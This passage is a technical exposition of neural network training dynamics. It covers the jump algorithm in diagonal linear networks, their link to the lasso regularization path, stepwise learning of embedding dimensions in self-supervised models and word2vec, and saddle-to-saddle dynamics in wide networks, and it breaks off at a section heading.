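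This is an example of mirror flow, the continuous-time version of mirror descent. Mirror flow adds up the gradients in a transformed copy of the coefficient, here $\tfrac12\operatorname{arcsinh}(\beta_i/\varepsilon^2)$, and then transforms back, whereas ordinary gradient flow adds them up in the coefficient itself. For coefficients well above $\varepsilon^2$, the copy is close to a logarithm, so adding a fixed amount to it multiplies the coefficient by a fixed factor. This description is useful because the loss $L$ is convex in $\beta$, although it is not convex in the weights.

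Suppose the only training example has inputs 1 and 0.5 and correct output 1. Any coefficients with $\beta_1+0.5\beta_2=1$ fit it. Ordinary gradient flow from zero reaches $(0.8, 0.4)$, because the second gradient is always half the first. In the diagonal network $G_2$ is also half of $G_1$, but when $\varepsilon$ is small, the hyperbolic sine makes $\beta_1$ much more than twice $\beta_2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, training ends with $\beta_1$ close to 1 and $\beta_2$ at about 0.0007. With a very large $\varepsilon$, the hyperbolic sine stays in its linear range and the network also reaches $(0.8, 0.4)$.

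Woodworth and colleagues proved the general rule in 2020. Among all coefficients that fit the data, gradient flow selects those that minimize a penalty that is close to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)\sum_i|\beta_i|$ for small $\varepsilon$. The sum of absolute values is the $\ell_1$ norm, and minimizing it tends to make many coefficients zero.

### The jump algorithm

This rule describes the end of training. Pesme and Flammarion derived the whole path in the limit of small $\varepsilon$. Since the wait at the origin grows like $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, they measured time in those units, with $\tau = t/\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, and rescaled the accumulated gradient in the same way, to $h_i = G_i/\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. While a coefficient is small, its size is then about

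$$|\beta_i| \approx \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^{2(1-|h_i|)}.$$

If $|h_i|$ is below 1, the coefficient tends to zero with $\varepsilon$. If $|h_i|$ were above 1, the coefficient would grow without bound as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, which Pesme and Flammarion proved cannot happen. A coefficient can therefore be nonzero in the limit only when its accumulated gradient is exactly at a threshold, $+1$ for a positive coefficient and $-1$ for a negative one.

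These conditions determine the path. It starts with all $\beta_i$ and $h_i$ at zero and repeats three steps:

1. Hold $\beta$ fixed. Each $h_i$ changes at the constant rate $-\partial L/\partial\beta_i$. For nonzero coefficients this rate is zero, so they stay at their thresholds.
2. Wait until another coordinate reaches $+1$ or $-1$.
3. Move $\beta$ to the minimum of the loss under sign constraints: $\beta_i\ge0$ where $h_i=1$, $\beta_i\le0$ where $h_i=-1$, and $\beta_i=0$ elsewhere.

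The process stops when the gradient is zero. Each earlier point is a saddle of the loss as a function of the weights, and its coefficients are the best fit that uses only its nonzero coordinates. The theorem is that gradient flow in rescaled time converges to this piecewise constant path as $\varepsilon$ tends to zero, uniformly on any closed interval that contains no jump. The loss falls at every jump, and the last point is the fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. The process takes at most $2^d$ steps for $d$ coordinates. Pesme and Flammarion learned after submitting the paper that researchers in compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, already used the same algorithm.

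The data must be in general position, which guarantees that step 3 has a unique answer. Each input coordinate has a list of its values over the $n$ examples. General position means that, even after changing the sign of any of these lists, no list lies on the point, line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through any $\min(n,d)$ or fewer of the others. Two identical input coordinates violate this condition, but data from a continuous probability distribution satisfy it with probability one.

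Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, proved that their more general algorithm for two-layer networks reproduces this path.

For whitened inputs, coordinate $i$ switches on at $\tau = 1/|\beta_i^*|$, where $\beta^*$ is the target. Coefficients of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 therefore switch on at $\tau \approx 3.3$, 5 and 10. Pesme and Flammarion showed that nearly uncorrelated inputs give nearly the same path, with no coordinate switching off. For these three coefficients, their condition requires the covariance matrix of every set of up to six inputs to have eigenvalues within about 2.7% of one.

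The next coordinate to switch on does not always have the largest gradient at the current saddle. A coordinate at $h_i=0.9$ with gradient 0.02 needs another 5 units of time, while one at 0.2 with gradient 0.1 needs 8. The path therefore depends on progress the coefficients made during earlier plateaus, while they were still too small to affect the loss. Always following the steepest way down from the current saddle would give orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that does not always end at the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm.

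### A coefficient that returns to zero

Pesme and Flammarion work through an example with two correlated inputs and the target $-0.2x_1+2x_2$. The inputs have average squares of 0.5 and 0.05, and their average product is 0.1. The initial rates of $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 0.1 and 0.08, so $x_1$ reaches its threshold first, at $\tau=10$.

| Rescaled time | Coefficients | Loss | $(h_1,h_2)$ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
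| 0 to 10 | (0, 0) | 0.07 | (1, 0.8) |
| 10 to 13.3 | (0.2, 0) | 0.06 | (1, 1) |
| 13.3 to 46.7 | (0, 1.6) | 0.006 | (−1, 1) |
| after 46.7 | (−0.2, 2) | 0 | (−1, 1) |

The first coefficient should be negative, but the network initially makes it positive. The second input accounts for most of the output, and the first input is correlated with it, so the first input alone is a weak substitute for the second. When the second input reaches its threshold, at $\tau=13.3$, the best fit has a negative first coefficient, but $h_1$ is still $+1$, which restricts the coefficient to positive values or zero, so the coefficient returns to zero. It becomes negative only after $h_1$ has moved from $+1$ to $-1$, which takes another 33 units.

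The delay comes from the conserved quantity $u_i^2-v_i^2$. Kunin and colleagues explain that, because of it, the weights must pass back through their tiny starting values before their product can change sign. Shrinking to that size and growing again both take time proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

The number of active coordinates in this example is 0, 1, 1 and then 2. The second jump produces by far the largest drop in the loss, but it replaces one coordinate with another, so the effective width stays the same. In another example from the same paper, with three inputs, the count goes 0, 1, 1, 3 because the last jump brings back a coordinate that had switched off and also adds a new one. A drop in the loss therefore need not add a feature, and training can remove structure it has already built.

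The two explanations of why simple solutions come first also make different predictions here. A model with only the first input and a model with only the second both have one coefficient and a learning coefficient of 1/2, but the second model has a tenth of the loss. Ignoring bounded terms, the posterior would therefore never give more weight to the first model. Gradient flow still visits the first model because the first input has the larger gradient at the origin.

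This detour is hard to see at practical initialization scales. In ordinary time, the plateau at 0.06 lasts about $3.3\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, or 23 units for $\varepsilon=0.001$, while the first coefficient takes about 22 units to rise from 10% to 90% of its plateau value. Pesme and Flammarion ran some simulations with $\varepsilon$ as small as $10^{-120}$. Their theorem gives no rate of convergence, and they observed that the match with the limiting path worsens quickly after each saddle.

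### Deeper networks and trained starting points

As with the modes of a fully connected network, constant factors in the starting weights affect the limiting path only in networks deeper than two layers. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved that networks with three or more layers follow the same kind of algorithm, but that each coordinate has its own pair of thresholds, which depend on the relative sizes of its starting weights. The paper describes the waiting time as the remaining distance to the threshold divided by a speed, which is the size of the gradient. Training then minimizes a weighted sum of absolute values, and the weights in that sum can change which inputs the network uses. In the paper's example with two data points and four inputs, the ordinary $\ell_1$ norm selects the third and fourth inputs, but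 halving the penalty on the first input makes the solution use the first and fourth.

The result assumes gradient flow, and finite steps do not exactly conserve quantities such as $u_i^2-v_i^2$. In a simulation with a step size of 0.1, Zhao and colleagues saw a coefficient change sign without first shrinking all the way back to its starting size.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further on a new task, changes the initial values of $h_i$. They are $+1$ or $-1$ for coefficients that the earlier training made nonzero, and zero for the rest. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied this path for random Gaussian inputs. The first refit removes relevant coefficients that have the wrong sign. For one of these to return, its $h_i$ must travel a distance of 2, compared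 with 1 for a relevant coefficient that started at zero.

If every inherited coefficient is relevant and has the right sign, and the data have no noise, exact recovery needs on the order of $k + m\log d$ examples, where $k$ is the number of relevant inputs and $m$ is the number still missing. Irrelevant inherited coefficients are harder to handle because they may switch off and on again before the network has found all the relevant ones. With noisy data, Declèves and colleagues' guarantee therefore rules out new irrelevant coefficients but not inherited ones.

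### The lasso regularization path

The lasso is a standard method for finding sparse regression coefficients. It minimizes

$$L(\beta) + \frac1\tau\sum_i|\beta_i| ,$$

and its regularization path is the set of solutions obtained as $\tau$ grows and the penalty weakens. At $\tau=0$ all coefficients are zero, and as $\tau$ tends to infinity they approach the fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, so this path and the network's have the same endpoints. In between, lasso coefficients change continuously and the network's coefficients jump. For a target coefficient of 0.3 and uncorrelated inputs, both become nonzero at $\tau=3.3$, but at $\tau=4$ the lasso coefficient is 0.05 and the network's is already 0.3.

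The average of the network's coefficients from time 0 to $\tau$ is a better match. In this example it is also 0.05 at $\tau=4$, and it equals the lasso coefficient at every other time too. The reason is that the gradient of a squared error is linear in $\beta$, so the average gradient along the path is the gradient at the average coefficients $\bar\beta$. Hence

$$h_i(\tau) = -\tau\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta_i}(\bar\beta).$$

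A vector solves the lasso problem if the right-hand side, evaluated at that vector, lies between $-1$ and $1$ for every coordinate and equals the coefficient's sign wherever the coefficient is nonzero. The average always satisfies the first condition, and it satisfies the second if every coordinate with a nonzero average is still at the threshold whose sign matches that average.

Berthier (2022), in *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved that this happens when every input is positively correlated with the output and no two inputs have a positive average product. The proof used $\beta_i=u_i^2/4$, which keeps coefficients nonnegative. Under these conditions, coordinates never switch off, each switches on at the same rescaled time as in the lasso with nonnegative coefficients, and the average of the trajectory converges to the lasso solution. Even then, the coordinates that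 lower the loss most need not switch on first. In one of Berthier's simulations with four inputs, the last coordinate to switch on lowered the loss the most.

*Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) later gave a more general condition. If the product of $\tau$ and each lasso coefficient only rises or only falls as $\tau$ grows, the averaged trajectory minimizes the lasso objective in the limit of small initial weights. Otherwise, the paper's theorem bounds how far the average is from optimal, and the bound grows with how much the products reverse direction. Of 1,000 random problems with three examples and four inputs, 76% met the condition. In every case Berthier plotted, the averaged trajectory's lasso objective was within 4% of the minimum, and the gap was about ten times smaller when the condition held.

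The example with the returning coefficient fails the condition. Its average equals the lasso solution until $\tau=13.3$. After that, $h_1$ leaves its threshold, but the average still includes the earlier positive values of $\beta_1$. At $\tau=40$ the average is about $(0.017, 1.07)$ and the lasso solution is $(0, 1.1)$, although the average's lasso objective is only 1.6% above the minimum. The two agree again from $\tau=50$, once negative values of $\beta_1$ have cancelled the positive ones. The lasso path also removes the first input and brings it back, but gradually, with the coefficient shrinking to zero between $\tau=13.3$ and $\tau=16.7$ and reappearing at $\tau=50$. The theorem's condition concerns such reversals in the lasso path itself.

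Stopping training early thus has an effect similar to adding an explicit penalty. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) tested this using the current coefficients instead of their average over time, and replaced the $\ell_1$ norm with a penalty that depends on the initialization. Stopped networks and penalized regressions with the same training error had coefficients about equally far from the true ones. They could still use different inputs, so this result does not establish that coordinates switch on and off in the same order in both.

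## Self-supervised models learn embedding dimensions one at a time

Self-supervised learning trains a network on data without labels. One common version makes two altered views of each picture, for example by cropping, recoloring or blurring it. The network turns each view into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training makes the two embeddings more similar. This goal is not enough on its own, because a network can meet it perfectly by giving every picture the same embedding, without learning anything. Researchers call this failure collapse.

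Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, prevent collapse with a loss built from correlations. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation, over a batch of pictures, between coordinate $i$ of the first view's embedding and coordinate $j$ of the second's. The loss is

$$\sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2 + \rho\sum_{i\ne j} C_{ij}^2 ,$$

where $\rho$ is a positive constant. The first sum is small when each coordinate agrees across views, and the second is small when different coordinates carry different information. Zbontar and colleagues tested the embeddings by training a linear classifier on the network's internal features. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was 71.4% with both sums, 57.3% with only the first and 0.1% with only the second.

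### The equation for one mode

Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, solved a simplified case. They set $\rho=1$, replaced correlations with plain average products, and used a single linear layer, so that the embedding of $x$ is $Wx$. Write $x$ and $x'$ for the two views of one input. The data then enter only through the cross-view correlation matrix

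$$\Gamma = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[x x'^\top + x' x^\top\bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The loss is $\|W\Gamma W^\top - I\|^2$, with $I$ the identity matrix, and gradient flow is

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -4\,(W\Gamma W^\top - I)\,W\Gamma .$$

Each eigenvector of $\Gamma$ is a direction in the input, and its eigenvalue $\gamma$ is large if the inputs vary a lot in that direction and the variation survives the change of view. These directions are the modes of the problem. Suppose the weights start aligned, so that $W=USV^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are eigenvectors of $\Gamma$, $U$ is a rotation and $S$ is diagonal. Then $W\Gamma W^\top$ equals $U\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma_js_j^2)\,U^\top$, both rotations drop out, and each mode follows its own equation:

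$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 4\gamma s\,(1-\gamma s^2).$$

If $\gamma$ is positive, $s$ grows until $\gamma s^2=1$, so its final size is $1/\sqrt\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is negative, which happens when the change of view tends to reverse a pattern's sign, $s$ shrinks to zero.

The quantity $c=\gamma s^2$ is the mode's eigenvalue in the matrix $C$. It obeys $dc/dt = 8\gamma c(1-c)$, the same logistic equation as a mode of a supervised two-layer network, except that every mode now rises to 1. From a small starting size $s_0$, it is half grown at

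$$t_{1/2} \approx \frac{1}{8\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{\gamma s_0^2},$$

so apart from the logarithm the wait is inversely proportional to $\gamma$. The loss is the sum of $(1-\gamma_js_j^2)^2$ over the embedding dimensions. With three dimensions and $s_0=0.001$, it starts at 3 and falls as follows.

| $\gamma$ | Half-rise time | $c$ from 10% to 90% | Final $s$ | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
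| 0.3 | 6.3 | 5.3 to 7.2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 9.6 | 8.3 to 11.0 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 20.1 | 17.4 to 22.9 | 3.2 | 0 |

Every mode lowers the loss by exactly 1, so $\gamma$ affects only how fast a mode is learned. In supervised learning, the strength of a mode also affects how much it lowers the loss.

Unlike a single linear layer trained with labels, a self-supervised one has plateaus because its loss is of fourth degree in the weights. Replacing $W$ by $-W$ leaves this loss unchanged, so its gradient is zero at $W=0$, and small weights take a long time to move away from that point.

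When more modes have positive $\gamma$ than the embedding has dimensions, many sets of modes can reach zero loss. Simon and colleagues proved that the set with the largest values of $\gamma$ does so with the smallest weights. With two dimensions and the three modes above, the sum of squared weights is 8.3 for the two strongest modes and 15 for the two weakest. Gradient flow from small weights ends at the solution with the strongest modes because they fill the available dimensions before the others have grown.

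The solution for aligned weights is exact. For random starting weights, Simon and colleagues derived, without a full proof, that the trajectory approaches an aligned one as the initialization scale $\varepsilon$ tends to zero, provided the leading eigenvalues are distinct. They track the part of a weaker mode $k$ that lies along the embedding direction of a stronger mode $j$. This part grows at the weaker mode's rate until the stronger mode has filled that direction, when its size is of order $\varepsilon^{1-\gamma_k/\gamma_j}$. For $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$, this size is about 0.005 when the eigenvalues are 0.3 and 0.2, but about 0.23 when they are 0.22 and 0.20. Modes with similar eigenvalues therefore still mix at very small initialization scales.

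One experiment tested this prediction by training a linear model with ten embedding dimensions and starting weights of about $10^{-7}$ on pairs of crops from 500 small photographs. The measured loss and eigenvalues closely followed the predicted steps.

### From linear models to deep networks

The same solution applies to any model that is linear in a fixed set of features $\phi(x)$, even if there are infinitely many of them. Simon and colleagues rewrote it using only the kernel, the inner product $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$ for each pair of inputs. From the kernel one can compute a matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues as $\Gamma$, and its leading eigenvectors determine the final embeddings. The kernel version applies to infinitely wide networks whose internal features stay fixed during training. Supervised training of these networks has no plateaus, but self-supervised training does if the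 embeddings start small.

Real networks do change their features, so Simon and colleagues ran experiments with ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on the STL-10 photograph collection. They trained it with three losses, Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg. SimCLR rewards the network for matching each view to its partner among the other pictures in the batch. VICReg penalizes differences between views, low variance and correlated coordinates. In one set of runs, they multiplied the usual starting weights by 0.093 for Barlow Twins, 0.087 for SimCLR and 0.133 for VICReg. They had tuned these factors to give clear steps without slowing training too much. The eigenvalues of the embeddings then rose from near zero one after another with all three losses. Eigenvalues measured in the hidden layers rose at the same times, which the theory doesn't explain.

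The steps were less distinct with ordinary starting weights. At any given time the eigenvalues formed two groups, grown and not yet grown, with few in between, and they moved from the lower group to the upper during training. With Barlow Twins and VICReg, they may have moved a few at a time. Simon and colleagues were surprised to see steps even in SimCLR's loss curve, and invited others to replicate the result. They didn't immediately see steps with BYOL, in which the network predicts the embeddings of a slowly updated copy of itself.

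These runs are good evidence that the dimension of the embeddings grows gradually, but weaker evidence that $\Gamma$ determines the order. Predictions from the kernel at the start of training agreed poorly with the ResNets. With the kernel taken after training, the theory captured 52% to 62% of the space spanned by the learned embeddings, compared with 2.5% for a random space of the same dimension. But the kernel's leading eigenvectors alone, without any information about which views belong together, captured 45% to 51%.

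Steps can also blur together because there are too many of them. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* shows that in supervised networks, the separate steps merge into continuous growth when the number of features increases in proportion to the size of the network, even when the initial weights are very small.

Some self-supervised methods may never leave the starting point. *Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) studies joint-embedding predictive architectures, which predict the embedding of a whole input from a partly hidden version of it. In these models, the collapsed solution also minimizes the loss. In a linear model, a mode grows away from collapse only if a driving term exceeds a decay term. The driving term comes from the agreement between views, and the decay term comes from the prediction network and the variance of the visible part. The number of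 growing directions limits the rank that can emerge. Since decay is quadratic in the prediction network's weights and drive is linear, halving those weights doubles the ratio of drive to decay. Experiments with more than 800 configurations of a model for tabular data confirmed the predicted boundary between learning and collapse. BYOL also has a prediction network and a slowly updated copy of its encoder, so a similar competition might be why its steps were harder to find, though nobody has tested this.

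### Word embeddings

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found the same kind of growth in a language task. The algorithm word2vec gives every word a vector and trains the vectors so that words found near each other in text have large inner products and randomly paired words have small ones. Karkada and colleagues replaced its loss with a fourth-degree approximation around zero and weighted the word pairs so that each entry of the matrix of inner products counts equally. The loss then becomes, up to a constant factor and an added constant,

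$$\|WW^\top - M\|^2, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur together and $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$. A pair that occurs together exactly as often as chance predicts has $M_{ij}=0$, a pair three times as frequent has $M_{ij}=1$, and a pair that never occurs together has $M_{ij}=-2$.

This is symmetric matrix factorization, so the vectors learn the eigenvectors of $M$ one at a time. Learning an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$ takes a time of about $\frac1\mu\ln(\mu/s_0^2)$, in suitable units, and lowers the loss in proportion to $\mu^2$. The eigenvalue therefore determines both how fast an eigenvector is learned and how much it lowers the loss, as in supervised learning but not in Barlow Twins. The result for random starting weights again relies on a derivation that Karkada and colleagues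 expect can be made rigorous.

In the experiments, 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words were trained on two billion words of Wikipedia. The measured growth of the singular values closely matched the theory, even with word2vec's ordinary starting weights. The first three directions corresponded to biography, government and geography. On a standard test of analogies, the simplified model scored 65.1%, compared with 68.0% for word2vec. Factorizing the matrix that word2vec would fit if its vectors had unlimited dimension scored only 8.4%, because the entries of that matrix diverge for pairs of words that rarely occur together.

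Karkada and colleagues also tested which simplification produces the clean steps. The fourth-degree approximation hardly changed how the singular values grew, so the steps came from the weighting of word pairs. Weighting can also remove the steps. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) found that, in a simplified model of next-word prediction, a weighted squared error made the network learn all its singular directions at once. The order therefore depends on the designer's choice of loss as well as on the data.

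### The missing likelihood

The loss in the Bayesian account is an average of negative log-probabilities, one per example. The Barlow Twins loss squares averages taken over a whole batch, so it doesn't split into one term per picture. Zbontar and colleagues motivate it with the information bottleneck, the idea of keeping information about the picture while discarding information about the distortion, but they don't specify a probability model for the data.

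Without a probability model, the loss has no natural scale. Multiplying it by ten makes gradient flow follow the same path ten times faster, but in a posterior it has the same effect as ten times as many examples. One remedy is a tempered posterior, proportional to $\varphi(W)e^{-NL(W)}$, where the researcher chooses $N$ freely. The volume argument still applies, so there is still a free energy with complexity term $\lambda\log N$. But the loss doesn't determine how many examples a given $N$ represents, so a transition at $N=500$ could correspond to 500 pictures or 5,000.

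The other two kinds of loss are closer to likelihoods. SimCLR's loss is the negative log probability of picking the right partner from the batch, but that probability depends on which other pictures the batch contains. The original word2vec loss, without extra weights, is the negative log-likelihood of a classifier that distinguishes real word pairs from random ones. Its sample size would be the number of pairs, but random pairs can be generated without limit. The fourth-degree approximation breaks this interpretation because the implied probabilities of "real" and "random" no longer add up to one (at an inner product of 2, they add up to 0.94). One could instead treat the entries of $M$ as measurements with Gaussian noise, so that the squared error corresponds to a proper likelihood. But $n$ would then be the number of noisy copies of the whole matrix, which has no direct relation to the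 amount of text.

For the linear Barlow Twins model, a tempered posterior also fails to reproduce the order through $\lambda$. If all eigenvalues of $\Gamma$ are positive, changing variables to $\widetilde W = W\Gamma^{1/2}$ turns the loss into $\|\widetilde W\widetilde W^\top - I\|^2$, which doesn't contain $\Gamma$. A solution with only the strongest mode and one with only the weakest then have the same loss, and a rotation of $\widetilde W$ turns one into the other, so the loss has the same shape around both. Neither $\lambda$ nor any other complexity measure that depends only on that shape can rank them. Gradient flow learns the strong modes first because its speed depends on the coordinates used for training, and strong modes grow faster in the original weights.

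The prior can still distinguish the modes. A Gaussian prior with unit variance on the original weights favors small weights and hence large $\gamma$. It gives the solution with only the $\gamma=0.3$ mode a density 28 times that of the solution with only the $\gamma=0.1$ mode. Gradient flow favors the same mode, but the prior's contribution is in the bounded part of the free energy, and the density ratio stays at 28 however large $N$ becomes. The gap between the two modes' half-rise times, 14 units in the example above, grows without limit as the initial weights shrink.

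## How narrow solutions sit inside wide networks as saddles

The linear, diagonal and self-supervised models all plateau near saddles where they use only part of their capacity. Such saddles exist in a much broader class of networks. Zhang and colleagues proved that for every critical point of a narrow network, any wider network of the same architecture has critical points that compute the same function. For example, a 50-unit network has critical points that compute the best fit of a one-unit network, and these are usually saddles.

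Their framework describes a layer as a sum over interchangeable units,

$$\sum_i \phi(x;u_i)\,v_i ,$$

where $u_i$ holds the incoming weights of unit $i$ and $v_i$ its outgoing weights. In a fully connected layer, a unit is a hidden neuron. In a convolutional layer it is a kernel, a small set of weights that the network applies at every position of an image, and in an attention layer it is an attention head. Other layers may come before or after this one.

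### Adding a unit without changing the function

Take a network with a single output and squared loss, and let $e$ be its remaining error on an input, the target minus the output. At a critical point, every unit satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[e\,\phi(x;u_i)\bigr]=0, \qquad v_i\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[e\,\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial u_i}\Bigr]=0 .$$

We can add a copy of unit $i$ with the same incoming weights and split the outgoing weight between the two, with $(1-\gamma)v_i$ for the original and $\gamma v_i$ for the copy. The output stays the same, so the error does too. The gradient of each weight is either unchanged or multiplied by $\gamma$ or $1-\gamma$, so it is still zero. Since $\gamma$ can be any number, one critical point of the narrow network becomes a line of critical points in the wider one.

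A second way is to add a unit whose incoming weights make its output $\phi$ zero for every input, and to set its outgoing weight $v$ to zero. The gradient with respect to $v$ is then zero because $\phi$ is zero, and the gradient with respect to the incoming weights is zero because $v$ is zero.

Fukumizu and Amari discovered both constructions in 2000, in fully connected networks with one hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues extended them to convolution and attention, and added two more that work only for certain kinds of units. If doubling a unit's incoming weights doubles its output, as with ReLU, the new unit can be a rescaled copy of an old one. If the output is linear in the incoming weights, the new unit can be a combination of several old ones.

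| New unit | Units that allow it | Simulated networks that came near such saddles |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | any | none |
| Zero | any that can output zero for all inputs | quadratic networks, linear attention |
| Rescaled copy | ReLU, linear | ReLU networks, with and without convolution |
| Combination of several units | linear | linear networks, with and without convolution |

A linear network with modes of strength 0.3 and 0.2 illustrates why these points are usually saddles. With one hidden unit, the network can at best learn the stronger mode, which gives a loss of 0.02, its global minimum. With two units, the same function is still a critical point, but the second unit can lower the loss by starting to learn the weaker mode, so the point is now a saddle. In nonlinear networks, the embedded points are saddles under mild conditions, though some can be local minima. The construction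 also works in several layers of a deep network at once.

### Paths on which a wide network stays narrow

The same relations between units also define invariant manifolds. If two units start with equal incoming and equal outgoing weights, they receive equal gradients and stay equal. A unit with zero weights stays at zero. ReLU units with proportional weights stay proportional, and linear units that start linearly dependent keep the same dependence.

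On such a manifold, a narrower network can compute the same function. One unit with a doubled outgoing weight can replace two equal units. If one ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights are $\gamma > 0$ times those of another, the second unit, with its outgoing weight multiplied by $1+\gamma^2$, can replace the pair. Each independent relation lowers the effective width by one. A network of 50 ReLU units whose weights are all positive multiples of one another therefore has effective width one, and gradient flow cannot raise it.

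This suggests how a network gets from one saddle to the next. Suppose it is at a saddle of effective width $h$, and a small push breaks exactly one of the relations between its units. The weights then lie on a manifold of effective width $h+1$. They stay on it as the loss falls and can stop only at another critical point on it. If $h+1$ units cannot fit the data, that point is normally the next saddle.

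Random initial weights break all of the relations slightly, so explaining the staircase also requires a reason why one deviation grows much faster than the rest. Zhang and colleagues identified two such reasons, one that depends on the data and one that depends on the initial weights.

### Directions that grow at different rates

When a unit's output is linear in its incoming weights, small initial weights of order $\varepsilon$ grow as they do in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, growing fastest along the strongest mode. By the time a unit's component along that mode reaches order 1, the rest of its weights are of order $\varepsilon^{1-s_2/s_1}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the strengths of the two strongest modes. The same power law separates the modes in self-supervised learning. All units grow this way, and their weights end up nearly proportional to one another, so the weight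 matrices have low rank but few zeros. Near the next saddle, the same calculation applies to the part of the input-output correlation that the network has not yet fitted.

### Units that grow at different rates

Other units are quadratic in their incoming weights. One example is a head of linear attention, a simplified form of attention that omits the usual normalization step (the softmax). Its output contains the product of two sets of weights, the keys and the queries. With the outgoing weight included, three small numbers multiply each other, and a unit's growth rate depends on how large the unit already is. The simplest equation of this kind is

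$$\frac{dv}{dt}=v^2, \qquad\text{with solution}\qquad v(t)=\frac{1}{1/v(0)-t}.$$

If two units start at 0.01 and 0.008, the first reaches 1 at $t=99$, when the second has grown only to $1/(125-99)\approx0.04$. Under the linear equation $dv/dt=v$, both would grow by the same factor, so the second would be at 0.8 when the first reached 1.

| Starting values | Second unit when the first reaches 1, under $dv/dt=v^2$ | Under $dv/dt=v$ |
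|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 0.001 and 0.0008 | 0.004 | 0.8 |

Under the quadratic equation, the second unit is still of order $\varepsilon$ when the first reaches ordinary size, so smaller starting weights leave it further behind. Zhang and colleagues derived the same scaling for the full equations of a quadratic unit with many incoming weights. All the units but one are still of order $\varepsilon$ at that point, so the weights become sparse. They conjecture that cubic and higher powers separate the units at least as strongly, and a simulated cubic network behaved this way.

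The distinction also matters for interpreting or shrinking a trained network. After sparse growth, each learned piece sits in its own unit, and the unused units can be removed without hurting performance. Low-rank growth instead spreads every piece across all the units.

### Tests of the two mechanisms

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions about width. If growth separates directions, extra units should hardly matter, because they all grow along the same direction. If it separates units, extra units should shorten the plateaus, because with more random starting values, the gaps between the largest ones are smaller. In the example above, a second unit starting at 0.0098 would already be at 0.33 when the first reached 1. As predicted, adding hidden units to a linear network in simulations barely changed its loss curve, while adding heads to a linear attention model shortened its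 plateaus.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the data by giving each task three singular values proportional to $1$, $2^{-\kappa}$ and $3^{-\kappa}$, and lowering $\kappa$ to bring them closer together. This shortened the plateaus in both models. At $\kappa=0$, where all three values are equal, the linear network had only its first plateau and then learned everything in a single drop in the loss. The attention model still had several plateaus, which come from chance differences between the heads' initial weights. The Bayesian account does not include these differences.

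A third test separated the effect of small weights from the effect of being close to an invariant manifold, since the two usually occur together. Linear networks started from large low-rank weights plus a small random perturbation, which put them far from every saddle but close to a manifold of low effective width. The loss fell exponentially at first, without an initial plateau, and then went through plateaus and S-shaped drops. This staircase therefore doesn't require small weights. When the rank of the large weights already matched what the task required, the loss fell in a single exponential drop, even though the network ended with low-rank weights. The network's features changed substantially in this case, although researchers often take an exponential loss curve as a sign that features are barely changing.

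Large random weights of full rank are far from all of these manifolds, which is why the staircase fades as the initialization scale rises. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the distance to the nearest manifold of low effective width determines how strongly a network learns features.

They also trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits. Each network had two outputs, and its loss went through two plateaus. For the linear network, the theory predicts a longer second plateau when a particular singular value of the unlearned part of the task is smaller. This value was 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 and 1.38 for 3 and 5, which are harder to distinguish, and the second plateau was correspondingly longer for 3 and 5. In both kinds of network, each drop in the loss coincided with the growth of one singular value of the first-layer weights.

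### Why tanh networks can miss the next saddle

Tanh is almost linear near zero, so a two-layer tanh network with small initial weights starts out behaving like a linear network, and the weights of its units become nearly proportional. In a ReLU network, proportional units act as one unit because doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output. Tanh doesn't have this property, since $\tanh 2$ is 0.96 while $2\tanh 1$ is 1.52. Once the weights are no longer small, two proportional tanh units of different sizes compute a function that no single tanh unit can, and they need not stay proportional.

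Tanh networks have invariant manifolds, on which units are equal or zero, but early growth does not bring the weights near them. After the first drop in the loss, nothing drives the weights toward the saddle of a one-unit network, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not follow saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. Replacing $\tanh z$ with $z\tanh z$ restores the staircase-shaped loss curve in their simulations. This function is quadratic near zero, so one unit outgrows the others, which stay near zero and leave the network close to an invariant manifold.

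A staircase thus requires training to start near a manifold with fewer effective units than the task needs, which large random weights prevent. The path away from each saddle must also follow a manifold with only a few more effective units, which does not happen in tanh networks.

### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

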